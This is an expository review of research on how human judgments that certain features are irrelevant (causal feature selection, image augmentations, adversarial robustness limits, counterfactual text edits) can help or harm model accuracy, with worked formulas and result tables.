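| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The strict causal set performed worst for every method. With XGBoost, using all the features instead of only the causal ones raised accuracy by 4.0 points in the familiar domains and by 7.1 points in the new ones. If the extra features had been shortcuts that worked only in the training domains, the gain should have shrunk in the new domains.

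The arguably causal set did about as well as the full set, and slightly better for three methods. So people lost very little on average when they excluded only features they considered implausible or thought were effects of the outcome. Performance suffered when they kept only features they were nearly certain about.

The two invariance methods did worst overall, but Reddy and colleagues averaged five random settings of each method, which may be unfair to methods that need careful tuning. Nastl and Hardt tried 50 settings for each method and found that the causal methods typically performed between ordinary models trained on the causal set and those trained on the arguably causal set.

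### A reply: the causes were unstable

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that these results don't count against the theory. In three tasks where using all features had helped most, they looked at concept shift (a change between domains in how a feature relates to the outcome). Many of the features labelled causal or arguably causal had the largest shifts. These included place of birth and race in the income task, and age and difficulty seeing in a task about public health insurance. Many features without a causal label shifted little or not at all. A model with all features could rely on these stable relationships, so it is not surprising that it did better.

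They also built an artificial example in which the causal features win. The outcome is

y = ax + s · bᵀr + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal ones, a and b are fixed weights, and the noise has a variance of 1. The number s is 1 in training. If s is still 1 in the test data, a linear model with all the features does better than one with only x. If s is −1, so that every non-causal link reverses, the model with only x does better.

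Their equation also shows how far the links must weaken before discarding r pays off. Let V be the variance of bᵀr, and suppose that r is unrelated to x, has an average of zero, and that there is plenty of training data. The expected squared errors are then

- with all features: 1 + (1 − s)²V
- with only x: 1 + s²V

When s is 1, the full model's error is 1 and the causal model's is 1 + V. When s is −1, the full model's error is 1 + 4V and the causal model's is still 1 + V. The two models are equally good when s is 0.5, so in this example an overseer gains by discarding the non-causal links only if they lose more than half their strength.

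Nastl and Hardt found much the same in their own simulations, in which they changed one part of an artificial system at a time, by varying amounts. Models with all features performed better unless the change was large and affected only the anti-causal features. They also agree that their results don't contradict the theory, and say that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. So the two groups disagree less about the evidence than about whose work it calls into question. Nastl and Hardt think that advocates of causal methods now need to find real datasets on which those methods work, while Machlanski and colleagues fault the study for not checking that the chosen features were stable.

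### Did the experts misjudge the causes, or was causation the wrong test?

An unstable link may mean that a feature labelled causal isn't a cause. Nastl and Hardt concede that they probably mislabelled some features. To test whether this mattered, they removed one feature at a time from the causal set and added one at a time to the arguably causal set. Their conclusions held except in the online exercise. This rules out dependence on one wrong label but not on several at once.

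Algorithms that infer causes from data did no better. One of them, called PC, found causes in only four of 14 tasks. For diabetes, it classified high blood pressure as a cause, but Nastl and Hardt regard it as a consequence. For unemployment, it classified occupation and whether the person had worked recently as causes, though not having worked recently is surely a result of unemployment rather than a cause.

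But a feature's link to the outcome can be unstable even when its label is right. Nastl and Hardt mention studies in which smaller classes improved teaching results much more in Tennessee than in California. Class size can be a cause in both states even if its effect depends on other factors, which the data may not record. Reddy and colleagues think that such unrecorded factors explain most of the pattern. They concentrate on hidden confounders, which influence both the recorded features and the outcome. For example, when the task is to predict who receives food stamps, a state's economic policy may affect both household income and the chance of receiving them.

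Suppose an outcome is y = x + u, where x is a recorded cause and u is a hidden factor. In one state, x averages 2 and u is 10, so y averages 12. In another, x averages 8 and u is 0, so y averages 8. Within each state y rises with x, but a model trained on both states with only x as an input will learn that y falls as x rises. If the data also contain a feature that tracks u, even one that causes nothing, the model can correct for the difference between states and recover the true effect of x. Reddy and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, adding such features reduces concept shift, and they confirmed it on simulated data.

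A non-causal link can also be reliable. *Feature salience* (2026) gives the example of two biological measurements that share a cause. If that cause affects both in the same way in every population, one measurement will predict the other everywhere, though neither influences the other.

Both explanations are probably partly true, but the second would hold even for experts who made no mistakes. A perfect list of the causes of diabetes would still leave out its symptoms, and in most of these tasks, symptoms and other non-causal features were stable enough to be useful. Nastl and Hardt sorted features by causation and did not try to guess which would improve predictions. Their study is therefore strong evidence against using causation as the test of relevance, but only weak evidence that people judge relevance badly.

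### How good a judgment needs to be

A better target for an overseer is the Markov boundary, the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant for prediction. It consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. In the earlier lung cancer example, it includes smoking, coughing and allergy but not yellow fingers.

Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary for Tabular Prediction*, measured how much knowing this set improves prediction. They generated 3,450 artificial tasks, so they knew the correct set for each one. Each task had 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 examples, with training and test data from the same source. Restricting a model to the correct set lowered its typical error by a median of 35% for ridge regression, 24% for a neural network, 12% for TabPFN, a large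 model already trained on millions of artificial tables, and only 4% for XGBoost, which already does some feature selection. The gains were small below 200 features and largest when most features were redundant.

Perfect judgment of which features are relevant can help a good deal, but imperfect judgment often doesn't. When Wan and colleagues replaced the correct set of features with an algorithm's estimate, predictions were rarely better than when the model used every feature. With 200 features, the best of three algorithms improved TabPFN's predictions in only 37% of tasks.

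For every model and number of features that Wan and colleagues report, leaving out a needed feature hurt performance more than including a redundant one. More data reduces the harm from a redundant feature, but not the minimum error that a missing one leaves. According to a formula they fitted to TabPFN's results, a selection had to contain roughly 80% of the needed features before it was likely to beat using every feature. An overseer who isn't confident of reaching that level should usually leave the doubtful features in, at least when the model will work on data like its training data.

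### What doctors overlooked

Medicine offers more direct tests, because its experts have explicit rules for which parts of an image to grade. For decades, pathologists have graded breast tumours by how far the cancer cells form tubes, how abnormal their nuclei are and how many are dividing. The standard grade does not include the stroma, the supporting tissue around those cells.

Beck, Sangoi and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival*, built software that measured 6,642 features of the cancer cells and the surrounding stroma in microscope images from 248 patients in the Netherlands and 328 in Vancouver. The resulting score predicted survival in both groups, independently of the clinical and molecular measures doctors already used. Three features of the stroma were more strongly associated with survival than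 the features of the cancer cells.

The pathologists were right to include the features in their grade, but they left out the stroma. The link was found only because someone decided to measure the stroma as well. Software that measured only the cancer cells could not have found it, however many patients it was trained on.

*An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar gap in the reading of knee X-rays. Radiologists grade knee arthritis on a standard scale, but patients with the same grade can differ greatly in how much pain they report. Black patients report more pain than others at the same grade, which might suggest that the cause lies outside the knee. The researchers had data on 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or were at risk of it. They trained a neural network to predict each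 patient's reported pain, rather than the radiologist's grade, from the X-ray.

The standard grade accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black patients and others, and the network's score accounted for 43%. The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the grade left out. It is less clear what that information is, because the network's score doesn't identify which damage causes the pain. The choice of label was crucial, because a network trained to reproduce the radiologists' grades would have been unlikely to learn anything the radiologists ignored.

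Researchers tend to publish cases like these because the experts had missed something, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. Nastl and Hardt describe two medical examples in which human knowledge was a better guide than the data. In one, a model was meant to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Hospitals routinely sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where the treatment made them less likely to die than other patients. A model that learned this pattern would treat asthma as a sign of low risk, and might recommend sending home the patients who most needed care.

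In the other example, models were trained on hospital records from 2001 and 2002. Their accuracy dropped sharply when the hospital changed its record system in 2008, but it held up well when the researchers first grouped the raw entries into expert-defined concepts, so that different ways of recording the same bodily quantity counted as one feature. The experts had in effect correctly declared the form of the record irrelevant.

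### What people know about their own judgments

Overseers often decide what a model should use by asking what they or other experts use. Psychologists have tested how reliable such reports are. In a typical study, a judge rates many cases, each described by the same few cues, and then says how much each cue counted. The researchers fit a linear formula to the ratings and compare its weights with the stated ones. (Psychologists use "cue" for any piece of information available to the judge.)

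Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) reviewed this work in *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment* and found that judges tended to overestimate how much they relied on minor cues and underestimate how much they relied on a few major ones. The fitted weights are uncertain when cues are correlated, because the fitted formula can't separate reliance on one cue from reliance on another. Still, if the pattern is right, a list of features based on experts' reports will more often be too long than too short. By Wan and colleagues' measurements, a list that is too long does less harm than one that is too short. The stated weights would be a poor guide to which features to cut.

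People can also fail to notice an influence on their judgment. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied its influence when the researchers asked.

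Nisbett and Wilson describe another experiment in which students judged a job applicant from a file whose details the researchers varied. The students' accounts of which details had swayed them were mostly inaccurate, but closely matched the guesses of people who had never seen the file. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their judgments using shared ideas about what ought to matter. Overseers may do the same when they call a feature irrelevant. If so, agreement among several overseers is weak evidence that they are right, because they may all be relying on the same ideas.

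These experiments concern people's insight into their own judgments, which is different from knowing what predicts an outcome. Dawes was more optimistic about the latter in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), arguing that people are good at choosing which variables to look at but bad at combining them. In one comparison, judges predicted graduate students' grades from ten pieces of information, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. A formula that gave the ten items equal weight reached 0.60, and formulas with random weights averaged 0.51. For these formulas, people only had to choose the items and say whether each was a good or a bad sign.

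This is good evidence that the variables people choose contain useful information, often more than people manage to extract from them. But an overseer who discards a feature assumes that it contains no useful information. The evidence doesn't show this, because neither the judges nor the formulas had access to the variables people left out.

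## What do image models lose when told to ignore colour, position or small changes?

Judgments that a feature is irrelevant are easy to test with images, because a researcher can change one property of a picture and ask people whether it still shows the same thing. Standard training methods also include several such judgments, so one mistaken judgment can affect many models.

### Changes too small to matter

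An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing the pixels so slightly that nobody would notice. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. The usual defence, robust training, sets a limit ε on the size of a change and trains the model to give the right answer for every change within the limit. For a classifier f, the aim is to minimise the average, over images x with labels y, of

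max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[f(x + Δ) ≠ y]

where Δ is the change, ‖Δ‖ is its size, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. An image therefore counts as an error if even one permitted change makes the model wrong. The label y stays fixed whatever the change, so the formula contains an irrelevance judgment: no change smaller than ε can alter what the picture shows.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this judgment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They measured the size of an alteration as the largest change to any single pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Their limit was 0.4, for which other researchers had already published defences. For each of 100 test images, a program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing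 small rotations and shifts, and altered the test image to resemble it within that limit. One of the team also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and original digits.

One of the defences, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, came with a proof that for 87% of test images, no alteration within the limit could change the model's correct label. On the automatically altered images, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the images altered by hand, they matched on 12%. The proof was valid, but the model kept its original label on images where the digit itself had changed.

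The hand-altered images are a fair test of the guarantee, because it covers every change within the limit, including deliberate ones. But they don't show how often such a model would fail in ordinary use, because someone designed them to make it fail.

Robust training made the problem worse. At the limit of 0.4, an ordinary network gave the new digit for 51% of the altered images that people read as a new digit, while five robust models gave it for between 8% and 27%. In another version of the test, an alteration could change a pixel by any amount but touched only about 25 pixels. The ordinary network then gave the new digit for 80%, and the robust models for between 27% and 58%. Some of these alterations went beyond what a particular model's designers had tried to resist, so not all of them show that the designers were wrong about which changes to ignore, but the models' answers were still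 wrong. Models trained with larger limits did worse, and even those trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary network.

Choosing a better limit, ε, doesn't solve the problem. For any picture there is a smallest change that turns it into something else. If ε is larger than that change, the model ignores a real difference, and if ε is smaller, harmless changes that exceed it may still fool the model. A limit avoids both mistakes only if every harmless change is smaller than every meaningful one, which isn't true under the usual measures of size. In one photograph used by Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple was a change of the same total size as random noise that people can't see. They proved that finding a measure without this defect is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because with such a measure one could label any picture correctly by copying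 the label of the nearest example.

Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the problem because MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits, unlike the altered ones. A model can therefore score well on it with crude features that small changes hardly affect. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to robust training, the models' answers moved closer to people's, though models trained with large limits still did worse than an ordinary network.

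The experiment covers only digits, because in 2020 nobody could train a model to resist large changes to more complex pictures. But the argument applies to other pictures too. Some researchers were already trying to make models resist changes of up to 32/255 to the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and others had shown that changes of that size can turn a picture of one class into a picture of another.

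### Invariances that nobody chose

Some of this insensitivity exists without robust training. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, were the first to describe excessive invariance, in which a model's output stays the same although the correct answer has changed. They built an image classifier that can run backwards to reconstruct the picture exactly from its final numbers. To classify the picture, it uses only the first 1,000 of those numbers, which are scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

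The researchers combined the scores from one picture with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second picture but produced exactly the first picture's scores for all 1,000 classes. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18, a standard network. The researchers also searched for images of this kind using an ordinary network that cannot run backwards, and found them, although the scores matched only approximately.

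No overseer had declared the content of these pictures irrelevant. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss. If X is the picture, Y its label, S the scores and N the unused numbers, then

I(Y; X) = I(Y; S) + I(Y; N | S)

The left-hand side is all the information the picture holds about its label. Training increases I(Y; S), the part the scores capture. Once the scores predict the training labels well, the network gains almost nothing by moving more evidence from N into S, even if that evidence would matter for unfamiliar pictures. To counter this, the researchers trained a second classifier to predict the label from N and penalised the network whenever that classifier succeeded.

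Robust training therefore partly enlarges a blind spot that ordinary models already have. In the digit experiment with a limit of 0.3, the ordinary network gave the new digit for only 33% of the images that people read differently, compared with 0% to 19% for the robust models.

### Cropping

Random cropping is among the most common augmentations for photographs. The training program cuts out a random part of each picture, sometimes as little as 8%, enlarges that part and keeps the label. People who use random cropping are declaring the object's position and size irrelevant, along with whatever the crop leaves out.

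In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet with crops of different strengths. Stronger cropping raised the average accuracy but lowered it sharply for a few classes. Accuracy on barn spiders fell from 68% to 46%, and on academic gowns from 62% to 40%. The damage also carried over to other tasks. The researchers froze the ImageNet networks and trained only a new final layer to recognise the 10,000 species in the iNaturalist collection. For one species, accuracy was 70% without cropping in the original training and 30% with it.

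These are extreme cases. An earlier study, *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021), compared networks trained on random crops with networks trained on a fixed central crop. On average, random cropping lowered accuracy for 12.3% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes per comparison, but only 17 classes lost accuracy in more than 70% of the comparisons. The worst losses were again severe, at 22 points for cassette players and 21 for "maillot", a kind of swimsuit.

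A fall in one class's accuracy also doesn't prove that people were wrong to call a feature irrelevant. Balestriero and colleagues saw similar falls when they varied weight decay, which penalises large weights and doesn't target any feature of the picture. Their better evidence against cropping comes from showing trained networks smaller and smaller parts of each picture. Some classes remained recognisable from 8% of the picture, while others became harder to recognise at around 50%, so no single rule about how much of a picture matters can suit every class.

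Much of the reported harm comes from ImageNet's labels. Each picture has only one official label, even if it shows several objects or fits two classes equally well. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, repeated the analysis with newer labels, for which annotators had listed every plausible answer. The 50 worst-hit classes lost an average of 5 points of accuracy under the official labels, but 1 point under the newer ones. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11. Barn spiders, the most striking example in the earlier paper, were mainly a labelling problem, since the strongest cropping gave the best accuracy for them under the newer labels.

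The remaining harm was real. Kirichenko and colleagues examined which classes the networks confused more often as cropping became stronger. They left out animal classes, whose labels are especially unreliable.

| Kind of confusion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closely related objects | 53% | Frying pan and wok |
| Objects that often appear together | 21% | Academic gown and mortarboard |
| Practically the same class | 16% | "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" |
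| Unrelated objects | 10% | Bath towel and pillow |

Confusions between classes are harmless only when the classes are practically identical. Cropping causes the harmful ones by making pictures from different classes look alike. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel, but it is still labelled "car". ImageNet also has a class for wheels, so the network is trained on almost the same picture with two different labels, and it learns to call some wheels cars. Conflicting labels like these set a minimum error for a constrained model.

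The crops that lower a class's accuracy therefore often come from images of other classes. Balestriero and colleagues had tried turning off cropping for the classes that lost accuracy, without success. When Kirichenko and colleagues repeated this, accuracy on the 50 worst-hit classes fell further, from 53.9% to 43.0%. They then adjusted the cropping of 50 other classes that, like "car", had attracted the most additional wrong answers. Accuracy on the worst-hit classes rose to 56.3%, and the overall average fell by only 0.1 points. Milder cropping for every class raised accuracy on the worst-hit classes further, to 59.1%, but lowered the overall average by about 2 points.

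Cropping seems to harm newer designs less, though not consistently. Balestriero and colleagues found that it failed to improve accuracy for 4.5% of classes in ResNet-50, 1.0% in a vision transformer and 0.1% in ConvNeXt, a newer network of the same general type as ResNet. But Kirichenko and colleagues found that cropping harmed a similar set of classes in a small vision transformer, and that adjusting the cropping for just ten classes raised accuracy on the harmed classes from 52.3% to 55.5%. They saw the same pattern with random colour changes, which often led models to confuse classes that differ in colour or texture.

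### When augmentations alone decide what counts as the same

Labels give a classifier some reason to keep any feature that separates the classes. Self-supervised training has no labels, so the augmentations carry more weight. In contrastive learning, a common form of it, the program makes two altered copies of each picture and trains the network to give them similar vectors, while giving different pictures different vectors. The loss for one picture is

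−log [ exp(q·k⁺/τ) / (exp(q·k⁺/τ) + Σ exp(q·k⁻/τ)) ]

where q and k⁺ are the vectors for the two copies, each k⁻ is the vector for some other picture, q·k measures the similarity of two vectors, and τ sets how sharply the loss responds to it. If the copies differ in colour, the network can lower this loss by ignoring colour. The designer makes that choice before anyone knows what the network will be used for.

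Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured what a network loses when it is trained to ignore orientation. They trained a network on 100 ImageNet classes with a common set of augmentations, then trained a simple classifier on its vectors to tell which of four orientations a picture was in. The classifier was right 61.1% of the time. When they added random quarter turns to the network's training, this fell to 43.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy at naming the object also fell, from 81.0% to 79.4%. Most photographs are the right way up, so orientation had apparently helped the network identify objects.

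They also built a network with several sets of output features. One set was invariant to changes of colour, orientation and texture, and each of the others stayed sensitive to one of the three. They could then restore sensitivity to one property at a time and test how well the network recognised 1,010 species, and objects in photographs with added noise, blur or bad weather.

| Features available to the classifier | Species | Damaged photographs |
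|---|---|---|
| Invariant features only | 38.5% | 48.0% |
| With colour | 42.9% | 47.1% |
| With orientation | 41.4% | 52.6% |
| With texture | 43.0% | 44.1% |
| With all three | 45.9% | 48.0% |

Colour and texture help to tell species apart. But restoring a network's sensitivity to texture lowered its accuracy on damaged photographs by about 4 points. Xiao and colleagues explain that texture is such a strong clue in ImageNet that a classifier relies on it too much, and that noise and blur destroy it. Whether a network should ignore texture therefore depends on whether it will classify sharp pictures of birds or blurred pictures of household objects.

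The table somewhat overstates the value of the restored features, because each row after the first also gives the classifier more numbers. As a check, Xiao and colleagues gave an ordinary contrastive network extra outputs but trained all its outputs to ignore all three properties. It reached 43.4% on species, against 45.9% for the network that kept the three properties. By that comparison, keeping them added 2.5 points, much less than the 7.4-point difference between the table's first and last rows.

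### Cells and handwriting

Most people can guess which changes to an everyday photograph leave the object the same, but this is harder when the classes differ subtly. In *No Free Lunch in Self Supervised Representation Learning*, Bendidi, Bardes and colleagues (2023) trained networks on microscope images of single cells, some of which had been exposed to one of three drugs. Many treated cells look like untreated ones to the naked eye. After training, the researchers used a program to sort the cells into two groups based on the network's vectors, and scored how well the groups matched the treatment, with 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one.

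| Training | Nocodazole | Cytochalasin B | Taxol |
|---|---|---|---|
| With slight random cropping | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| With strong random rotation instead | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| With two sets of augmentations chosen by an expert | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Ready-made network, for comparison | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Replacing cropping with rotation about doubled the score for two of the drugs. Bendidi and colleagues think cropping had lowered the scores by cutting off informative parts at the edge of the cell, though the gain could also have come from adding rotation. In another test, with nocodazole, a network trained with random crops grouped images by the number and size of the cells in them. When the researchers instead used a fixed crop around the central cell, the groups reflected some of the drug's effects on cell shape.

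The expert's combination did best for all three drugs. It used both sets of augmentations from that further test, each with its own loss. The researchers designed it after seeing the earlier results on the same collection of images, so part of its advantage may not carry over to other cells. Still, the comparison is good evidence that the augmentations usually used for photographs were a poor choice here, and that someone who understood cells could improve on them.

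With handwritten digits, the choice of augmentations determined what the network learned to recognise. One set included colour inversion, rotation and cropping, and a simple classifier trained on the resulting vectors identified 99.6% of digits correctly. Another set included vertical flips and random erasing, which destroy much of what distinguishes one digit from another, and accuracy was 62.1%. The second network's vectors still grouped fairly clearly, but by handwriting style, such as the thickness of the lines. Someone who checked only whether the groups were distinct might not have noticed that they reflected style rather than digit.

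Bendidi and colleagues found that small changes to the augmentations barely affected average accuracy on ordinary photographs, but raised accuracy for some classes and lowered it for others. Small crops made the network better at recognising caterpillars, probably because they made it rely on texture, but worse at recognising crocodiles.

### Backgrounds

Speicher and colleagues ran the clearest test of ignoring the background. They pasted small pictures of ten objects at random onto the photographs in CIFAR-10, so the object was irrelevant to recognising the photograph, and vice versa. They trained networks to recognise one, then froze them and trained only a new final layer to recognise the other.

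Learning to ignore the background helped a network recognise objects placed on photographs. A network trained on objects against plain black recognised only 25% of them once they were on photographs, while one trained with photographs behind the objects recognised all of them. But when the researchers reused both networks to classify the background photographs, the one that had learned to ignore them scored 13%, barely better than guessing, while the one trained on plain black scored 28% despite never having seen a background.

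The reverse experiment gave a larger difference. Among networks trained to classify the photographs, those that had practised ignoring pasted objects were 97% accurate on pictures containing them, against 89% for those that had never seen the objects. When the task changed to naming the objects, the networks that had practised ignoring them scored 15%, while the others scored 56%.

In both experiments, people were right that the feature was irrelevant to the original task, and became wrong only when the task changed. This is a serious risk for general-purpose image models, since their developers can't foresee every use. The risk is smaller if the new user can retrain the whole network. In related experiments, Speicher and colleagues found that the choice of invariances in the original training mattered less as the amount of retraining data grew.

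### Colour and orientation in medical images

The same choices arise in current models for examining tissue under a microscope. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) describes large models that developers trained on tissue images by self-supervised methods, with random crops, flips and rotations. A slice of tissue has no natural top or bottom, so the judgment that orientation is irrelevant is probably sound, but the models don't fully learn to ignore it. Averaging a classifier's output over the eight versions of an image made by quarter turns and reflections still improved accuracy, most of all for weaker models.

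Colour is more contentious. Pathologists stain tissue with dyes to make its structures visible, and the colours vary between laboratories. A model that relies on the exact shade may therefore fail on slides from another hospital. *MorphGen* (2025) cites an evaluation by Tellez and colleagues in which randomly changing stain colour during training improved results on outside test sets significantly more than standardising the colours did. But the stain can also help with diagnosis, so *TAP-Path* (2026), a system for distinguishing 32 types of cancer, allowed reflections, quarter turns and mild changes of contrast and brightness but avoided strong changes of colour.

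These positions are compatible if colour varies less between laboratories than between diagnoses. An overseer could then vary colour during training only as much as laboratories do, and the model could still use the larger differences. But if a diagnosis depends on a colour difference smaller than the variation between laboratories, then, as with the limit on pixel changes, any range wide enough to remove that variation will also remove the evidence.

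## What do text classifiers lose when people choose which words count?

People often choose which words a text classifier should use by rewriting its training examples. Kaushik and colleagues introduced one way to do this, called counterfactually augmented data, in 2020. An annotator edits a sentence as little as possible to change its correct label, and the model trains on both versions. One annotator turned a "highly fascinating and thoroughly captivating" thriller into a "highly expected and thoroughly mind-numbing" one.

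The model learns to ignore every word the annotator leaves unchanged, so nobody has to list the spurious features. But if several words could have changed the label and the annotator edited only one, the model also learns to ignore the other relevant words.

A 2022 talk by He He, *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, gives a small example. The original sentences are "The book is good" and "The movie is boring". An annotator edits them to "The book is not good" and "The movie is fascinating". A simple classifier that gives each word a weight, positive for praise and negative for complaint, learns the following:

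| Training data | book | movie | good | boring | fascinating | not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Original and edited sentences | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The edits remove the weights on "book" and "movie", as intended. They also remove the weight on "good", because the annotator negated the word instead of replacing it.

### Edits that miss part of the evidence

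In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example in which the first sentence describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The second sentence says that the two children near her are eating something, which follows from the first. An annotator changes "eating" to "drinking" to create a contradiction. Changing "two" to "three" would also have worked, but the annotator left the number alone, so "two" appears under both labels. A model trained on many such pairs may learn to check only the verb, whereas ordinary examples might have taught it to check the number too.

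Joshi and He analyse the problem with a linear model. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

x = yμ + noise

where μ lists how strongly each feature follows the label, and the noise has a variance of 1. Some features are robust, meaning that they follow the label in the same way in the test data. The others are spurious, and in the test data they are unrelated to the label. Write μ_r and μ_s for the two parts of μ, and suppose that each has a squared length of 1. With unlimited data, linear regression on the original examples gives the weights μ_r/3 and μ_s/3, so the model relies on both kinds of feature.

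An ideal edit moves every robust feature to the average value for the opposite label and leaves the spurious features unchanged. The spurious features are then uncorrelated with the label across the originals and edited copies combined. Regression gives them a weight of zero and the robust features a weight of μ_r/2, which is the best solution that ignores the spurious features.

Now suppose that annotators edit only some of the robust features. Let μ₁ be the part of μ_r that belongs to the edited ones, and let a be its squared length, so that a = 1 means complete edits. The unedited robust features also lose their correlation with the label, and regression can't distinguish them from spurious ones. It gives the edited features μ₁/(1 + a) and all the others zero. Joshi and He measure a model's error as the mean squared difference between its predictions and those of the best robust solution.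 On the test data, the errors are

- without edits: 1/6
- with incomplete edits: (1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

Incomplete edits are therefore worse than none when a is below 1/2. If a is 1/4, for example, the error is 0.30, compared with 0.17 for a model that never saw an edit. (The paper puts the threshold at about 0.767, but the proof in its appendix leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited robust features, which exists because both follow the label. Restoring it gives the formula above.)

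The threshold also depends on how badly the spurious features fail. If their link with the label reversed in the test data instead of disappearing, the unedited model's error would rise to 7/18, and incomplete edits would be worse than no edits only when *a* is below 1/8. An overseer who expects a shortcut to fail badly can therefore tolerate quite incomplete edits.

### Tests across kinds of edit

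Joshi and He then sorted real edits by type and trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 original inference examples and 700 edited copies. They trained a comparison model on 1,400 ordinary examples. The table gives accuracy on test sets that each contain one type of edit.

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase swaps | Numbers | Negation | Deletions |
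|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase swaps | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Models trained on word swaps or insertions did better on the same type of edit and usually did worse on others. The largest loss was on negation, where the model trained on insertions scored 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for the model trained on ordinary data. That test set has only 80 examples, so the gap is about 11 examples, and it shrank to 9 points when the researchers averaged over different samples of training data. The losses on word swaps and numbers are more reliable because they were measured on larger test sets.

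Phrase swaps were an exception. Models trained on them did better than models trained on ordinary data when tested on word swaps, insertions and deletions. Joshi and He suggest this is because phrase swaps are a broad category that covers many smaller changes.

Edited data gave better results on a second task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. Training on word swaps raised accuracy on every other type of edit, for example from 61.0% to 70.8% on number edits. Training on negation lowered accuracy on word and phrase swaps, but only by 2 to 3 points.

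One likely reason is that only 683 of the 9,427 training examples in that task were edited. When Joshi and He returned to inference with 7,000 examples, a tenth of them edited, training on one type of edit never lowered performance on another type by more than 1.5 points. The linear model predicts a similar pattern. An unedited feature's average link with the label falls to zero when half the examples are edited copies, but keeps 80% of its original strength when a tenth are. Mixing a modest number of edits into ordinary data therefore avoids most of the harm, but it also does less to stop the model from using whatever shortcut the edits were meant to remove.

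More varied edits helped too. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added one type of edit at a time. Accuracy on MNLI, a separate inference collection, rose as they added types, and with all types it was higher than with ordinary data. Adding more edits of the same types helped less. Beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary data gave better accuracy than the same amount of edited data, presumably because new ordinary examples kept adding new kinds of evidence while annotators kept making the same few changes.

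Annotators' habits can also strengthen the shortcuts that the edits are supposed to weaken. An easy way to turn an entailment into a contradiction is to insert "not". Of the examples with a negation word in the second sentence, 52% were contradictions in the original data and 66% were in the edited data. On MNLI examples that had a negation word but were not contradictions, a model trained on edited data scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for one trained on ordinary data.

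Later work accepted the diagnosis, and *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) calls the loss of unedited causal words the "myopia phenomenon". In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) gave a language model naturally occurring text to draw on when it wrote edits. The edits were more varied, and they improved accuracy on new inference and sentiment data more than other augmentation methods did. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) dropped the rule that an edit must be as small as possible, and its freer rewrites also beat minimal ones for sentiment. A freer rewrite leaves fewer words the same under both labels, so it accidentally marks fewer words as irrelevant.

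### Identity words

In comment moderation, people deliberately decide that identity words are irrelevant, whereas nobody had made that decision about numbers or negation in the experiments above. The decision is mostly right. Garg and colleagues measured what happens in exceptions such as "That's so gay", where replacing "gay" with another group should change the classifier's answer.

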